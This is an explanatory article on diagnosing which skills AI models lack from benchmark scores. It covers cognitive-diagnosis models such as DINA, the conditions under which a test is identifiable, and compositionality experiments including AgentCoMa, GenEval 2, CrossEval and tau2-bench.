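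A developer can also use the single-skill prompts to check the assumption that the skills are independent. Multiplying the single-skill rates of 0.90 and 0.60 gives a predicted score of 0.54 on the combined prompts. If the real score is 0.45, the model probably performs worse on at least one skill when it has to combine them. AgentCoMa, a benchmark for language models, allows this kind of check.

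Single-skill prompts aren't always necessary, though. Suppose both models also get colours right 80 percent of the time, and the benchmark has prompts for each pair of skills. Model A then scores 0.54 on counting with placement, 0.72 on counting with colour, and 0.48 on placement with colour. Its counting rate is √(0.54 × 0.72 / 0.48) = 0.90. The same calculation for model B gives 0.60. Other prompts that share some of the same skills can therefore help to explain a failure.

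The calculation uses three scores to find three unknown rates, so no score is left to test whether the skills are independent. It also fails when a model lacks one of the skills entirely. If model A could not count at all, it would score zero on both kinds of prompt that involve counting. The developer would have only the 0.48 score for placement with colour, and could not work out a separate rate for each.

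### What a test needs under DINA

Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if no two different sets of values for its unknowns predict exactly the same results. For DINA, the unknowns are the slip and guess for every item, and the share of test-takers with each combination of skills. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, proved that DINA is identifiable if, and only if, the Q-matrix meets three conditions:

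1. Every skill has at least one item that requires it alone.
2. At least three items require each skill.
3. After setting aside one single-skill item for each skill, no two skills have identical columns in the rest of the table.

The six cat prompts meet all three. Gu and Xu simulated a test with this structure, and the average squared error of their estimates fell about fivefold as the number of test-takers rose from 400 to 2,000. The proof assumes that the Q-matrix is correct, that every combination of skills occurs among the test-takers, and that having the required skills makes a pass more likely. It also assumes that results on different items are independent once the test-taker's skills are known.

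A test is complete if it has, for each skill, an item that requires only that skill. Gu and Xu trace this condition to *Cluster Analysis for Cognitive Diagnosis* (Chiu, Douglas and Li, 2009). Zhang and colleagues explain it with an incomplete test, which has one item for the first of two skills and one for both together. For an image model, the prompts could be "three cats" and "three cats on a sofa". A model that can't count will usually fail both, whether or not it can place a cat on a sofa, so the test reveals something about placement only for models that can count.

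The same thing happens in real tests. Zhang and colleagues analysed a much-studied fraction test with 20 items and eight skills, only two of which had items that tested them alone. There are 256 possible combinations of the eight skills, but under DINA the test could separate them into only 58 groups. One version of the analysis classified pupils who got every answer wrong as having every skill except subtracting numerators, including finding common denominators.

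Software will usually produce a diagnosis even when the items can't support one. In a simulation with 5,000 test-takers, Zhang and colleagues fitted the DINA model to the same answers ten times from random starting points. On the skill the items covered least well, the fits misclassified between 19 and 44 percent of test-takers. When the researchers withheld a diagnosis wherever the items couldn't determine one, the error rate fell to 4 percent, but 56 percent of test-takers got no diagnosis on that skill.

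**Three items for each skill.** A test of one skill with two items shows why each skill needs three. This test has five unknowns: a slip rate and a guess rate for each item, and the share of test-takers who have the skill. The test-takers fall into four groups (those who pass both items, only the first, only the second, or neither). Because the group sizes add up to 100 percent, the results give only three independent numbers, too few to determine the five unknowns. A third item raises both counts to seven.

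A designer could easily overlook that one single-skill item per skill is not enough when every other item requires both skills. Gu and Xu simulated a test with one item for each of two skills and eight items that required both. Even with 100,000 test-takers, two different explanations fitted the results equally well. In the true one, test-takers who lacked the relevant skill guessed each single-skill item correctly about 20 percent of the time. In the other, they guessed the first correctly 32 percent of the time and the second only 5 percent. A prompt set with one counting prompt, one placement prompt and otherwise only prompts that need both skills would have the same problem. Adding one more prompt for either skill alone would solve it.

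A benchmark can meet these conditions even if most of its items test several skills. WeGenBench averages about 2.7 labels per prompt, and a set like that can qualify if each label also appears on its own in at least one prompt. A formula in Gu and Xu (2018), *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix*, gives a minimum of only 18 items for 13 skills, the number of capability labels in both WeGenBench and Magic-Bench-377.

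But 18 prompts would be far too few in practice. Thirteen skills can combine in 8,192 ways, and ByteDance scored the test points of only six image models, so nobody could estimate how common each combination is. A developer usually wants to diagnose one particular model anyway. Gu and Xu note that identifiability doesn't guarantee this, because classifying individual test-takers reliably takes more and more items, however many others take the test. Unlike schools, AI developers can run the same prompt many times, which gives a precise success rate for that prompt but doesn't replace a variety of prompts.

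### Reading the averages for each label

Completeness also affects how developers should read an average for each capability label. Suppose that there are no slips or guesses, and that a grader gives a single pass or fail to each of the six cat prompts. Each skill appears in three prompts. The table shows how many of those three an image model passes:

| Skills the model has | Counting | Placement | Colour |
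|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Counting and colour | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three models count equally well, but their counting totals are 3, 2 and 1. Every row is different, so a model's full set of totals still shows which skills it has. Without the three single-skill prompts, the last two rows would both be all zeros.

Chiu and Seo's *Cluster analysis for cognitive diagnosis* describes a method by Chiu and colleagues that adds up each test-taker's marks for each skill, then groups test-takers whose whole sets of totals are similar. The method needs a Q-matrix but no estimates of slips and guesses. It also needs many test-takers, so a developer with six image models can borrow only the principle of comparing whole sets of totals.

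### What changes under other models

Some of these requirements relax if a missing skill does less damage than DINA assumes. A more general model, GDINA, lets each skill raise the chance of a pass separately. For an item that requires two skills:

P(pass) = β₀ + β₁α₁ + β₂α₂ + β₁₂α₁α₂

Suppose image models pass a prompt 10 percent of the time with neither skill, 40 percent with counting only, 30 percent with placement only, and 90 percent with both. The four β values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. DINA is the special case in which β₁ and β₂ are zero, so having only one of the skills does not raise the pass rate.

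Gu and Xu (2018) show that, for general models of this kind, a test can do without single-skill items in almost all cases. It is enough to have two separate sets of items, in each of which every skill can be paired with a different item that requires it, plus at least one further item for each skill. "Almost all" means that the exceptions make up a vanishingly small part of the range of possible parameter values, but DINA can be among them. In a simulation of a related case, estimates improved much more slowly when the true values were close to an exception. Single-skill items are therefore probably still valuable when a missing skill nearly always leads to a fail.

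In a compensatory model, telling the skills apart requires items that draw on them in different proportions. The image model with skill levels of 2 and 0 and the one with levels of 0 and 2 tied on a prompt that weighted both skills equally. On a prompt of the same difficulty with weights of 2 and 0.5, the first passes 95 percent of the time and the second 50 percent, although neither prompt tests a skill alone. But the analyst has to know the weights or fix some of them in advance. Otherwise many different pairs of "skills" will fit the same scores, and the scores can't show which skill is "counting".

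Gu and Xu show that the three conditions for DINA also apply to a model called DINO, in which any one of the listed skills is enough to pass, as when a maths problem can be solved by several methods. They expect weaker conditions to be enough when one skill is a prerequisite for another. This is reassuring for image benchmarks, because no prompt can test counting without requiring the model to draw something.

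All these results also depend on the labels. Gu and Xu prove that, under DINA, the same three conditions make it possible in principle to recover an unknown Q-matrix from test results. Analysts more often use test results to question labels that experts have assigned. *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026) used DINA to check the labels on an introductory physics test, and the model flagged 104 of 754 expert codings (14 percent) for review. The researchers changed a label only when all three coders agreed. In one case, they accepted that an item also required Newton's second law. With enough test-takers, a similar check might catch errors such as the missing quantity label on ByteDance's prompt for a square, two triangles and three circles.

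### Scoring each test point separately

Test points avoid much of this difficulty. If a grader marks "three black cats on a sofa" separately for counting, placement and colour, the prompt has three rows in the Q-matrix, each with a single 1. In the 0.54 example, 100 combined prompts would show directly that model A gets the count right in about 90 images and the placement right in about 60.

A finer scale for the overall mark doesn't have the same effect. In *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of DINA Models*, Lin and Xu (2023) studied items with several possible scores. They found that the same three conditions apply as for a pass or fail when every score above zero depends on the same set of skills, as with one overall rating from 1 to 5. A mark of 3 shows that the image partly succeeded, but not which part did.

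Lin and Xu also discuss a *sequential* model, in which the parts of an item come in a fixed order and each has its own row in the Q-matrix. The row lists the skills needed for that part once the test-taker has completed the earlier ones. This suits checks such as GenEval's, in which the program detects cats before counting them. Suppose an image model draws recognisable cats 95 percent of the time and, when it does, draws the right number 80 percent of the time. Its counting score is 0.76 if images without cats count as failures. The sequential model keeps the 0.95 and the 0.80 separate, so a developer can see how much of the shortfall comes from each step.

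Scoring each skill separately still measures it in the presence of other demands. If model A's counting rate is 0.90 on simple prompts but 0.80 when it must also handle position and colour, its counting score on multi-skill prompts will be 0.80. That is the right number for predicting performance on similar requests. But a developer who sees only the 0.80 can't tell whether the model is a mediocre counter or a good one that struggles when it has other demands to meet, and the remedies may differ. Prompts that test counting alone would help distinguish the two.

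Marks from the same image are also correlated. A confused composition can spoil both the number and the position, and a halo effect can lower both marks. A hundred images with three marks each therefore usually provide less information than 300 images with one mark each, and an analysis that treats the marks as independent will overstate its precision.

### How one assumed skill can change a diagnosis

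An evaluator also has to decide which skills to include. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026, first posted in 2025) argue that every benchmark score rests on a theory of capability, even when nobody states it. Reporting average accuracy, for example, treats all items as equally informative. They compared several theories on the same data, which came from seven small open language models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models did four tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and four from LMEntry, a set of elementary language tasks such as choosing the longer of two words.

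One analysis used a Q-matrix and DINA's rule that a task needs all its listed skills, but let skills vary by degree. In this analysis, a film recommendation task depended on a skill called Social Reasoning. The models did poorly on the task, and the only way to account for that was to give them low Social Reasoning scores.

A second analysis added a skill called World Knowledge, which affected the film task and a task about causes. Part of the poor performance was then attributed to a lack of knowledge, and the models' scores for Social Reasoning were markedly higher, even though their answers hadn't changed. Both explanations are plausible, since one question asks for a film similar to *Batman*, *The Mask*, *The Fugitive* and *Pretty Woman*, and a model could get it wrong because it knows little about the films on offer.

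The second analysis also added a skill called Retrieval and allowed skills to depend on each other, so the two analyses differ in more than one way. Comparing them can't show which diagnosis is correct, because Jo and Wilson had no independent measure of social reasoning. Seven models are also few for estimating skills, and other researchers have fitted related statistical models to much larger tables of scores. But the example does show the practical problem with having no item that tests a skill alone. Every task already depended on at least one of the original skills, so none tested World Knowledge by itself. Simple factual questions about the same films would help determine whether the models lacked knowledge or social reasoning.

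Jo and Wilson also warn against applying models of human test-takers to AI without changes. These models treat slips as random, but a language model's errors can depend systematically on how a question is worded. They found that scores on the original wording were sometimes as much as 15 percentage points above or below the average over 20 rewordings. If one person writes all the items for a skill in the same style, a language model's trouble with that style can look like a lack of the skill. Using several wordings of each item reduces this risk.

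Some evaluators would say that a benchmark doesn't need a theory of skills to be useful, as long as it predicts how satisfied users will be. Jo and Wilson see prediction and a theory of skills as complementary. A company choosing between image models might need only the prediction, while a developer who wants to improve one has to decide which skill to work on.

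## Controlled experiments: the same skill tested alone and in combination

An experimenter can test whether a model's skills get worse in combination by giving it the same demand alone and as part of a larger task. ByteDance's three counting examples make this comparison, but they are too few to settle the question. Researchers have run larger experiments on language models, image models and customer-service agents, and in most of them models do worse on the combination than on the parts. The size of the drop depends on what the researchers held constant. For image models, most of the drop is what you would predict by multiplying the chances of success on each part.

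### One question in three versions

Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCoMa*, tested language models on questions that need one commonsense choice followed by one arithmetic operation. Experts wrote the questions by hand and set them in everyday jobs for an AI assistant, such as housework, web shopping and travel planning. The test set has 180 questions, each in three versions. This is one of the published examples, in shortened form:

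| Version | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | A garage holds 6 hammers, 7 screwdrivers, 3 extension cords, a power drill and a leaf blower. Everything electrical goes in a cabinet. How many items is that? | 5 |
| Commonsense only | The same tools, without the numbers. Which of them go in the cabinet? | Drill, cords, blower |
| Arithmetic only | The same tools and numbers, but the drill, cords and blower are named as the things to store. How many items is that? | 5 |

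A model that answers the last two versions correctly knows which tools are electrical and can add one, three and one. If it gets the combined version wrong, it fails despite having both skills. The *compositionality gap* is the share of questions for which a model solves both parts separately, minus the share for which it solves the combined version. Both shares are measured on the same questions, so calculating the gap doesn't require assuming that success at one part is independent of success at the other.

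| Percent correct | Commonsense | Arithmetic | Both, separately | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 88 | 90 | 80 | 51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9 | 96.1 | 90.0 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 90.6 | 80.6 | 72.2 | 34.4 |
| People | 84.4 | 89.4 | 78.9 | 82.8 |

The average gap across the 16 models in the main comparison is 29 points, with a range of 17 to 38. The gap is no smaller for models trained to reason step by step than for ordinary ones. In about three-quarters of the failures on combined questions, the model had solved both parts separately. A developer who looked only at the single-skill scores would conclude that neither commonsense nor arithmetic needed much work, and would miss the source of most of the errors.

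People show no such gap. The 45 crowd workers had no calculators or web search. None of them saw two versions of the same question, so the 78.9 percent figure combines answers from different people and may understate how often one person would get both parts right. But that rate could not exceed 84.4 percent, the score on the commonsense part alone, so on these answers the human gap is at most about 2 points.

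### Length, familiarity and noticing the first step

Combined questions differ from their parts in other ways, including length, that could each account for some of the gap. The arithmetic versions are about as long as the combined ones, but the commonsense versions are a third shorter. Alazraki and colleagues padded the commonsense versions with the numbers from the combined question, which are irrelevant to the commonsense choice. With this padding, the 16 models' average score on the commonsense part fell from 88 to 81 percent.

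Irrelevant detail lowers accuracy, but only modestly. Multiplying 81 percent by the 90 percent for arithmetic gives 73 percent, but the models scored 51 percent. By this rough calculation, irrelevant detail explains about 7 points of the gap and leaves about 22 unexplained.

A combined question also requires the model to notice that it must make a choice. In one example, a user wants to burn 1,000 kilocalories, cardio and strength training burn them at different rates, and the user has done ten minutes of lunges. The model has to classify lunges as strength training without being told to. In the commonsense version, the model is asked directly to make that choice. To test whether a reminder would help, the researchers used self-ask, a prompting method in which worked examples show the model how to break a question into smaller ones. The average gap shrank only from 29 points to 27.

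The same 16 models show almost no gap on two older benchmarks whose questions combine two steps of the same kind. Bamboogle links two facts, for example by asking for the capital of Africa's second-largest country. The models answer both single-fact questions correctly in 53 percent of cases and the linked question in 52 percent. MultiArith links two arithmetic steps, and its gap is below 1 point. Combining steps is therefore not difficult in itself for these models.

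Alazraki and colleagues attribute the difference to the mixture of two kinds of reasoning. But MultiArith dates from 2015 and models score about 98 percent on it, which leaves little room for a gap. Both older benchmarks have also had more time to end up in training data. In a statistical test of how familiar a text is to a model, the combined AgentCoMa questions were less familiar than their parts. The gap may therefore come from mixing commonsense with arithmetic, from meeting an unusual type of question, or from both. A new benchmark of equally unfamiliar questions with two arithmetic steps would help separate these explanations.

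The researchers also identified the artificial neurons that contribute most to each answer in two small models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons for the combined questions overlapped by 39 percent with those for arithmetic and by 3 percent with those for commonsense. This is consistent with the model treating the combined question as an arithmetic problem and neglecting the commonsense choice that comes first. The pattern in these two models is suggestive, but nobody has shown that activating the missing neurons would correct the answers.

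Evidence on commercial models is more limited. An appendix reports a preliminary run of eight models from OpenAI and Google, which solved between 28 and 72 percent of the combined questions. One scored 84 and 90 percent on the parts but 46 percent on the combination. Another scored 72 and 76 percent on the parts and 68 percent on the combination, a gap of at most 4 points. The OpenAI models answered only 60 questions each, so their scores have a margin of error of up to 13 points. All eight models are older than the leading systems of late 2026, as are the open models behind the 29-point average.

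### Newer tests with speech, mathematics and web pages

Several studies from 2026 find similar gaps in other tasks, although they too use mostly small or older models. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) tests four open models that accept audio. Each recording contains two spoken questions, one after the other, that differ in background noise or in the speaker's gender or emotion. In the single-skill version, the model answers both questions, while in the combined version it has to answer only the one that matches a description, such as the question spoken over rain.

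The model hears the same recording either way, so the length of the audio can't explain a difference. Accuracy fell in 39 of 40 comparisons, by an average of 26.7 points. The researchers also measured how often each model could say which of the two questions matched the description. If a model answers only the question it selects, and selecting and answering are independent, its combined score should be about the product of the two rates. The table shows the results for spoken arithmetic with faint background sounds:

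| Model | Answers correctly | Selects correctly | Product | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 83.5% | 75.5% | 63% | 40.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | 86.9% | 58.5% | 51% | 58.5% |
| MiMo-Audio | 81.7% | 60.5% | 49% | 30.5% |
| Kimi-Audio | 83.4% | 67.8% | 57% | 30.0% |

Poor selection accounts for a large part of every drop in accuracy. In three of the models, the combined score is also 19 to 27 points below the product of the separate scores, so they lose further accuracy when they have to do both steps. Accuracy rose in only one comparison, when MiniCPM-o chose between a man's and a woman's voice, a selection it gets right 95 percent of the time. A developer with only the combined scores would not know that two of these models mainly need better selection, while others also lose accuracy in combining the steps.

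The scoring rule can enlarge such a gap. MiniCPM-o followed the required answer format in 93 percent of its single-skill responses but only 55 percent of its combined ones. Its score in the table's last column was 14.8 percent when a strict program looked for answers between the required tags, and 58.5 percent when another language model read the full response and picked out the intended answer. Liu and colleagues base the 26.7-point average on the more lenient method. Under the strict method alone, much of the apparent failure to combine skills would have come from formatting errors.

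*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough (2026)* breaks hard math problems into intermediate steps, or milestones, and tests models including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B on both the milestones and the original problems. For every model, the most common failure was solving the milestones separately but not the original problem, which happened in 33 to 48 percent of problem families. In these cases, the model still failed when the researchers supplied an outline of the solution, and even when they added the milestones' answers.

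Web tasks provide another test of whether the success rates for separate skills multiply. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) builds tasks from ten common types of web-page component, with 100 tasks at each size from three to eight components. Between the smallest and largest sizes, success fell from 85 to 19 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 97 to 46 percent for GPT-4o-mini. If every component had the same independent chance of success, the rate for eight components would be the rate for three raised to the power 8/3, or 65 percent for Qwen3-8B and 92 percent for GPT-4o-mini. The actual rates were far lower, so each component became harder as others were added. Larger tasks had more cluttered pages and also required more actions, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

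### How GenEval 2 scores the parts and the whole

GenEval 2 tests how well image models follow prompts as the number of requirements grows. It has 800 prompts, 100 at each length from three to ten parts. A program fills a template with up to three objects and adds numbers from two to seven, colours or materials, and relations such as "behind" or "chasing". For example, "two metal toys" has three parts, while a ten-part prompt asks for seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants.

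The benchmark's automatic scoring method, Soft-TIFA, turns each part into a question about the image. For four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows, there are seven questions, covering the two objects, two numbers, a colour, a material and a position. A vision-language model gives the probability of the correct answer to each. Soft-TIFA then averages the probabilities in two ways:

- The *arithmetic mean*, (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n, estimates how many of the parts are right.
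- The *geometric mean*, (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), falls sharply if any part is wrong, and stands in for success on the whole prompt.

In Kamath and colleagues' worked example, the image has the wrong number of bicycles and the wrong number of cows. The other five of the seven parts are right and have probabilities of 0.99, while the two wrong counts have probabilities below one in ten million. The arithmetic mean is therefore 0.71, and the geometric mean is 0.01.

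Geometric mean scores tend to be higher than the share of images that are entirely correct. If ten parts each had an independent 0.9 probability of being right, their geometric mean would be 0.9, but the chance of getting all ten right would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores 44.6 on this measure, while human judges found 31.0 percent of its images fully correct. The measure is better at ranking images than at estimating pass rates. Given one image that people passed and one that they failed, it scores the passed image higher 94.5 percent of the time.

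The judge is also much less accurate on some skills than on others. For actions such as chasing, Soft-TIFA gives four leading models an average score of 31.4, while people give them 65.0. A developer who relied on the automatic score would overestimate how much the models needed to improve on actions.

### How much of the fall is multiplication

The human ratings allow a fuller multiplication check. People judged half of the prompts, or 50 images per model at each length. Without prompt rewriting, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 84.4 percent of parts right and Qwen-Image got 82.0 percent. The predictions below raise those rates to the power of the number of parts.

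| Parts in the prompt | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, predicted % | 60 | 51 | 43 | 36 | 31 | 26 | 22 | 18 |
| Gemini, actual % | 58 | 58 | 42 | 36 | 18 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Qwen, predicted % | 55 | 45 | 37 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen, actual % | 58 | 46 | 40 | 34 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 2 |

Averaged over all lengths, multiplication predicts that Gemini will get 36 percent of whole prompts right, and it actually gets 31 percent. Multiplication therefore explains about nine-tenths of the drop from 84 percent. The same is true of Qwen. For prompts with up to six parts, the predictions are close, and there is no sign that the skills interfere with each other.

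On prompts with more than six parts, both models do worse than multiplying their success rates for the individual parts would predict. Gemini got 27 of its 200 longest prompts right, while multiplication predicts 48. The different mixture of skills in longer prompts doesn't account for the shortfall. Gemini's success rates are 99 percent for objects, 91 percent for attributes, 70 percent for counts and for positions, and 87 percent for actions. Multiplying the rates for the ten parts of the flamingo prompt gives 22 percent, and other ten-part mixtures give between 14 and 27 percent. Gemini's actual success rate on ten-part prompts was 4 percent.

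The longest prompts probably make models worse at some skills. One may be matching features to objects, since Kamath and colleagues report that many attribute errors come from putting a feature on the wrong object. That mistake is possible only when a prompt includes several objects. The published figures don't confirm this, because they give accuracy by skill and by prompt length but not for each skill at each length. GenEval 2 also has no one-part prompts, so it can't show how well a model counts when counting is the only task.

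Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-dev did better when prompts spelled out the same requirements at greater length, so the number of words does not seem to be the problem. When GPT-4o expanded each prompt into a detailed description of up to 110 words, the share of prompts that Qwen-Image got entirely right rose from 26.8 to 35.8 percent, and the share for FLUX.1-dev rose from 15.3 to 29.5 percent.

### An earlier design with single concepts

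The closest forerunner is *ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which starts with one object and adds *k* further concepts, chosen at random from eight categories such as colour, number, size and style. GPT-4o writes the prompt, then checks the resulting image by answering one question about each concept. An image gets a full mark only if it passes every question, and a second score records the fraction of concepts present. There are 300 prompts for each value of *k* from one to seven.

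With *k* = 1, the design comes close to a single-skill test, since the prompt adds only one concept to the object. DALL·E 3, the best of the eight models at the time, got perfect scores for colour and style, 0.75 for number and 0.61 for position. Scores for full prompts fell quickly as *k* rose. Several models scored below 25 percent with three added concepts and below 10 percent with four.

Wu and colleagues looked for a reason in LAION-5B, a collection of captioned images that many developers have used for training. The captions they sampled covered an average of 2.75 concept categories each and never more than six. Only 20 of about 880 captions described a position, while 476 mentioned a colour. If models learn to combine what they have seen combined, this would help to explain why positions are difficult and why performance falls with longer prompts. However, the evidence is a correlation,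 and the researchers didn't test the explanation by retraining a model on richer captions.

Comparing scores on short and long prompts also assumes that judges are equally careful with both, which they may not be. Human scores tracked GPT-4o's for most values of *k*, but at *k* = 7 people were much more generous, perhaps because they overlooked some requirements. People also contradicted themselves in about 9 percent of cases, passing an image as a whole and then failing one of its concepts, or failing it as a whole and then passing every concept.

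### Raising GenEval 2 scores by checking each part

By 2026, researchers were using a prompt's separate requirements to repair images as well as to score them. *EPIC* describes a system that checks a generated image against each requirement, then edits the image or draws a new one, depending on what failed. With the image model FLUX.2-Klein-9B, a single attempt scored 34.2 on GenEval 2's geometric measure and 79.1 on its arithmetic one. Repair raised these scores to 71.5 and 90.3, using about 14 runs of the image model per prompt. Drawing 32 images and keeping the one with the best overall rating raised the geometric score to only 41.6.

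This is good evidence that scoring the parts is useful in practice. However, the repair system uses a larger model from the same Qwen3-VL family as GenEval 2's standard judge, so some of the gain may come from the two models judging images similarly.

An overall score can also hide an uneven improvement. *EvoGen-Harness* (2026) reports a method for automatically improving the software around an image model. The method scores 0.71 on the geometric measure, compared with 0.45 for Google's Nano Banana alone. It also scores higher on counting (0.91 against 0.68), but lower on position (0.64 against 0.70) and actions (0.39 against 0.45). The overall score would mislead a developer choosing between them for pictures of people interacting.

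### Were the paired prompts simply harder?

AgentCoMa and GenEval 2 use artificial questions and prompts. *Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CrossEval, a benchmark with tasks meant to be closer to what people ask of chatbots. It covers seven single capabilities: English, Spanish, reasoning, coding, image recognition, using tools such as web browsers, and working with very long texts. It also covers seven pairs, which the researchers chose partly for how common they were in real user queries. One paired request is for the trend in Tokyo's rainfall over ten years, which requires a web search and some analysis.

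Each capability and each pair has 100 prompts. GPT-4o rates every response from 1 to 5, using three example responses and their human ratings as a guide, and the researchers convert the averages to a scale from 1 to 100. Across 17 models, the average score is 65.7 for single capabilities and 58.7 for pairs.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether the stronger or weaker capability matters more by looking at the 58 cases in which a model's two single scores differed by more than 3 points. The paired score was lower than both single scores in 38 cases, and in the other 20 it was between them but closer to the lower one. They call this pattern the "Law of the Weakest Link". It resembles the conjunctive model from educational testing, in which strength in one skill can't make up for the lack of another.

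But writers composed most of the paired prompts separately instead of adding a second skill to the single-skill prompts. They aimed for the same mix of 10 percent easy, 30 percent medium and 60 percent hard, but "hard" need not mean the same thing for two different kinds of task. A hard coding prompt might ask for one difficult function, while the pair of long text and coding includes finding bugs across a whole repository.

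The two Spanish pairs are an exception because only the language changes. The prompts for Spanish with reasoning are translations of the English reasoning prompts, and those for Spanish with images are translations of the image prompts. The table shows the average difference between each paired score and the weaker of the two single scores, across all models with the necessary results.

| Pair | Models | Average difference from the weaker single score |
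|---|---|---|
| Tool use and coding | 3 | +4.1 |
| Tool use and reasoning | 3 | +2.7 |
| Coding and reasoning | 17 | +0.3 |
| Spanish and images (translated) | 12 | −0.6 |
| Spanish and reasoning (translated) | 17 | −1.3 |
| Images and reasoning | 12 | −5.0 |
| Long texts and coding | 17 | −8.9 |

Scores hardly fall where the prompts match. The large falls come from two pairs whose prompts the writers composed separately, so harder prompts could explain much of the 7-point difference between the overall averages. The particular skills being combined may also matter. These models handle translation well, so adding it may be easier for them than combining long texts with coding. CrossEval can't separate these two explanations.

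The translations also make the weakest-link pattern look more general than it is. They account for 25 of the 58 cases, and in all 25 the model's Spanish score is higher than its score for reasoning or images. A translated reasoning prompt still tests reasoning, so we would expect its score to be close to the model's reasoning score, which is the lower of the two.

A second experiment by Zhong and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping the prompts fixed and changing the model. They had GPT-4o write general instructions meant to improve one capability and refine them over 100 rounds, then retested two models. With instructions about images, Claude 3 Haiku's image recognition score rose by 3.7 points, its reasoning score fell by 1.4, and its score for the two combined rose by 4.6. With instructions about reasoning, its image recognition score fell by 1.0 point, its reasoning score rose by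 2.9, and its combined score fell by 3.5. Both times, the combined score moved in the same direction as the score for image recognition, the weaker capability.

Across the two models, one capability improved while the other declined in ten cases, and the paired score followed the weaker capability in nine of them. This supports the weakest-link idea better than the 58 scores do, because the difficulty of the prompts can't have changed. The test is still small, and GPT-4o based the instructions on responses to CrossEval itself, so they may work less well on new prompts.

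### Taking one demand away from a realistic task

The opposite approach starts with a realistic task and removes a demand. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does this with technical support for a mobile-phone company. A customer reports, for example, that mobile data isn't working. The AI agent can look up the account and turn on roaming, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode on the phone. The agent has to work out what is wrong, explain what to do, and respond to what the customer finds. Another language model plays the customer and operates a simulated phone.

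The researchers built the tasks from small faults, each with a known cause, a known remedy and a test for whether the remedy worked. They combined these faults into 2,285 tasks and chose 114, balancing problem types and numbers of faults. A task counts as solved if the phone works at the end, whatever steps the agent took.

The tasks were run in two modes. In the standard mode, the agent and the customer each control their own tools. In the "no-user" mode, the agent controls all the tools and has nobody to guide. The faults and remedies are the same in both, so the difference in success rates, about 20 percentage points, estimates how much working through another person lowers the success rate. In the standard mode, GPT-4.1 solved 34 percent of the tasks, o4-mini 42 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49 percent. All three models are now well behind the leading ones.

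Dividing the failures this way is useful to developers because it shows that better technical reasoning alone would leave a large loss in communication. A single success rate from the standard mode would not reveal that loss.

However, removing the simulated customer removes its mistakes as well as the need to communicate with it. Barres and colleagues found customer errors in 16 percent of the conversations and critical ones in 6 percent, so perhaps 6 of the 20 points come from the simulation rather than the agent. But in the no-user mode, the agent also has the customer's 30 tools to choose from, as well as its own 13. If that makes the task harder, the measured difference understates the effect of dealing with a customer.

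*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) similarly tests current image models with 801 prompts that are hard because of strict constraints, not long lists of objects. One prompt asks for 23 dice that add up to 131. The best image model, Nano Banana Pro, met every hard constraint in 23.9 percent of the scored tasks, and GPT-Image-2.5 did so in 14.9 percent.

When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5's overall score rose to 33.0 percent. On prompts that require a calculation, like the dice, it rose from 6.5 to 55.8 percent. Rewriting alone isn't enough, since a different rewriting program, PromptEnhancer-32B, left the overall score almost unchanged at 15.1 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol probably worked out the answer, so GPT-Image-2.5 only had to draw it. Many failures on the dice prompts therefore seem to come from the calculation. On prompts about space and perspective,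 GPT-5.6 Sol's rewriting lowered the score from 18.4 to 12.5 percent, so those failures come from something that a better description doesn't fix.

### What each design holds constant

The designs differ in how precisely they measure the effect of combining skills and in how closely their tasks resemble real use.

| Benchmark | What stays the same | What changes | What it gives up in realism |
|---|---|---|---|
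| AgentCoMa | The situation, the objects and, in the arithmetic version, the numbers | Whether the model has to do one step or both | Short questions with exactly two steps and one right answer |
| GenEval 2 | The vocabulary, template and scoring | The number of requirements | Random combinations that few people would ask for |
| CrossEval | The rating scale and the intended mixture of difficulty | The prompts themselves, except in the Spanish pairs | Little, though each task is a single exchange |
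| τ²-bench | The faults, remedies and test of success | Whether the agent has to work through a customer | A simulated customer and a simulated phone |

AgentCoMa gives the most direct evidence that models can have two skills and still fail to use them together, because it compares versions of the same question. Alazraki and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks are often harder to separate into steps. CrossEval's requests are closer to real ones, but its comparison between single and paired capabilities is the weakest of the four. τ²-bench shows that a benchmark can be realistic and still isolate part of a task when the experimenter can remove that part cleanly. However, it measures how much communication as a whole lowers performance, and communication includes several skills, such as asking the right question and giving clear instructions.

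Designers of image benchmarks could use the same method on realistic prompts. They would take detailed requests that include a number, remove every other requirement, and compare how often the model gets the number right in the two versions. With one image per prompt and different requests for each version, they would need about 290 prompts of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in counting accuracy from 80 to 70 percent. Using the same requests in both versions could reduce that number, but only about 15 of the 377 prompts in ByteDance's Magic-Bench-377 have the quantity label.

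## Scoring studies: whether judges can rate one dimension without the others

A user asks for a black cat asleep on a sofa, and the model produces an attractive picture of a well-drawn black dog. A grader can rate the picture's beauty as usual, since beauty is a quality of the whole image, and can rate the anatomy if the standard is a dog's body rather than a cat's. Colour is harder to rate, because a pass credits the model with a black cat it didn't draw and a fail suggests a weakness in colour that it may not have.

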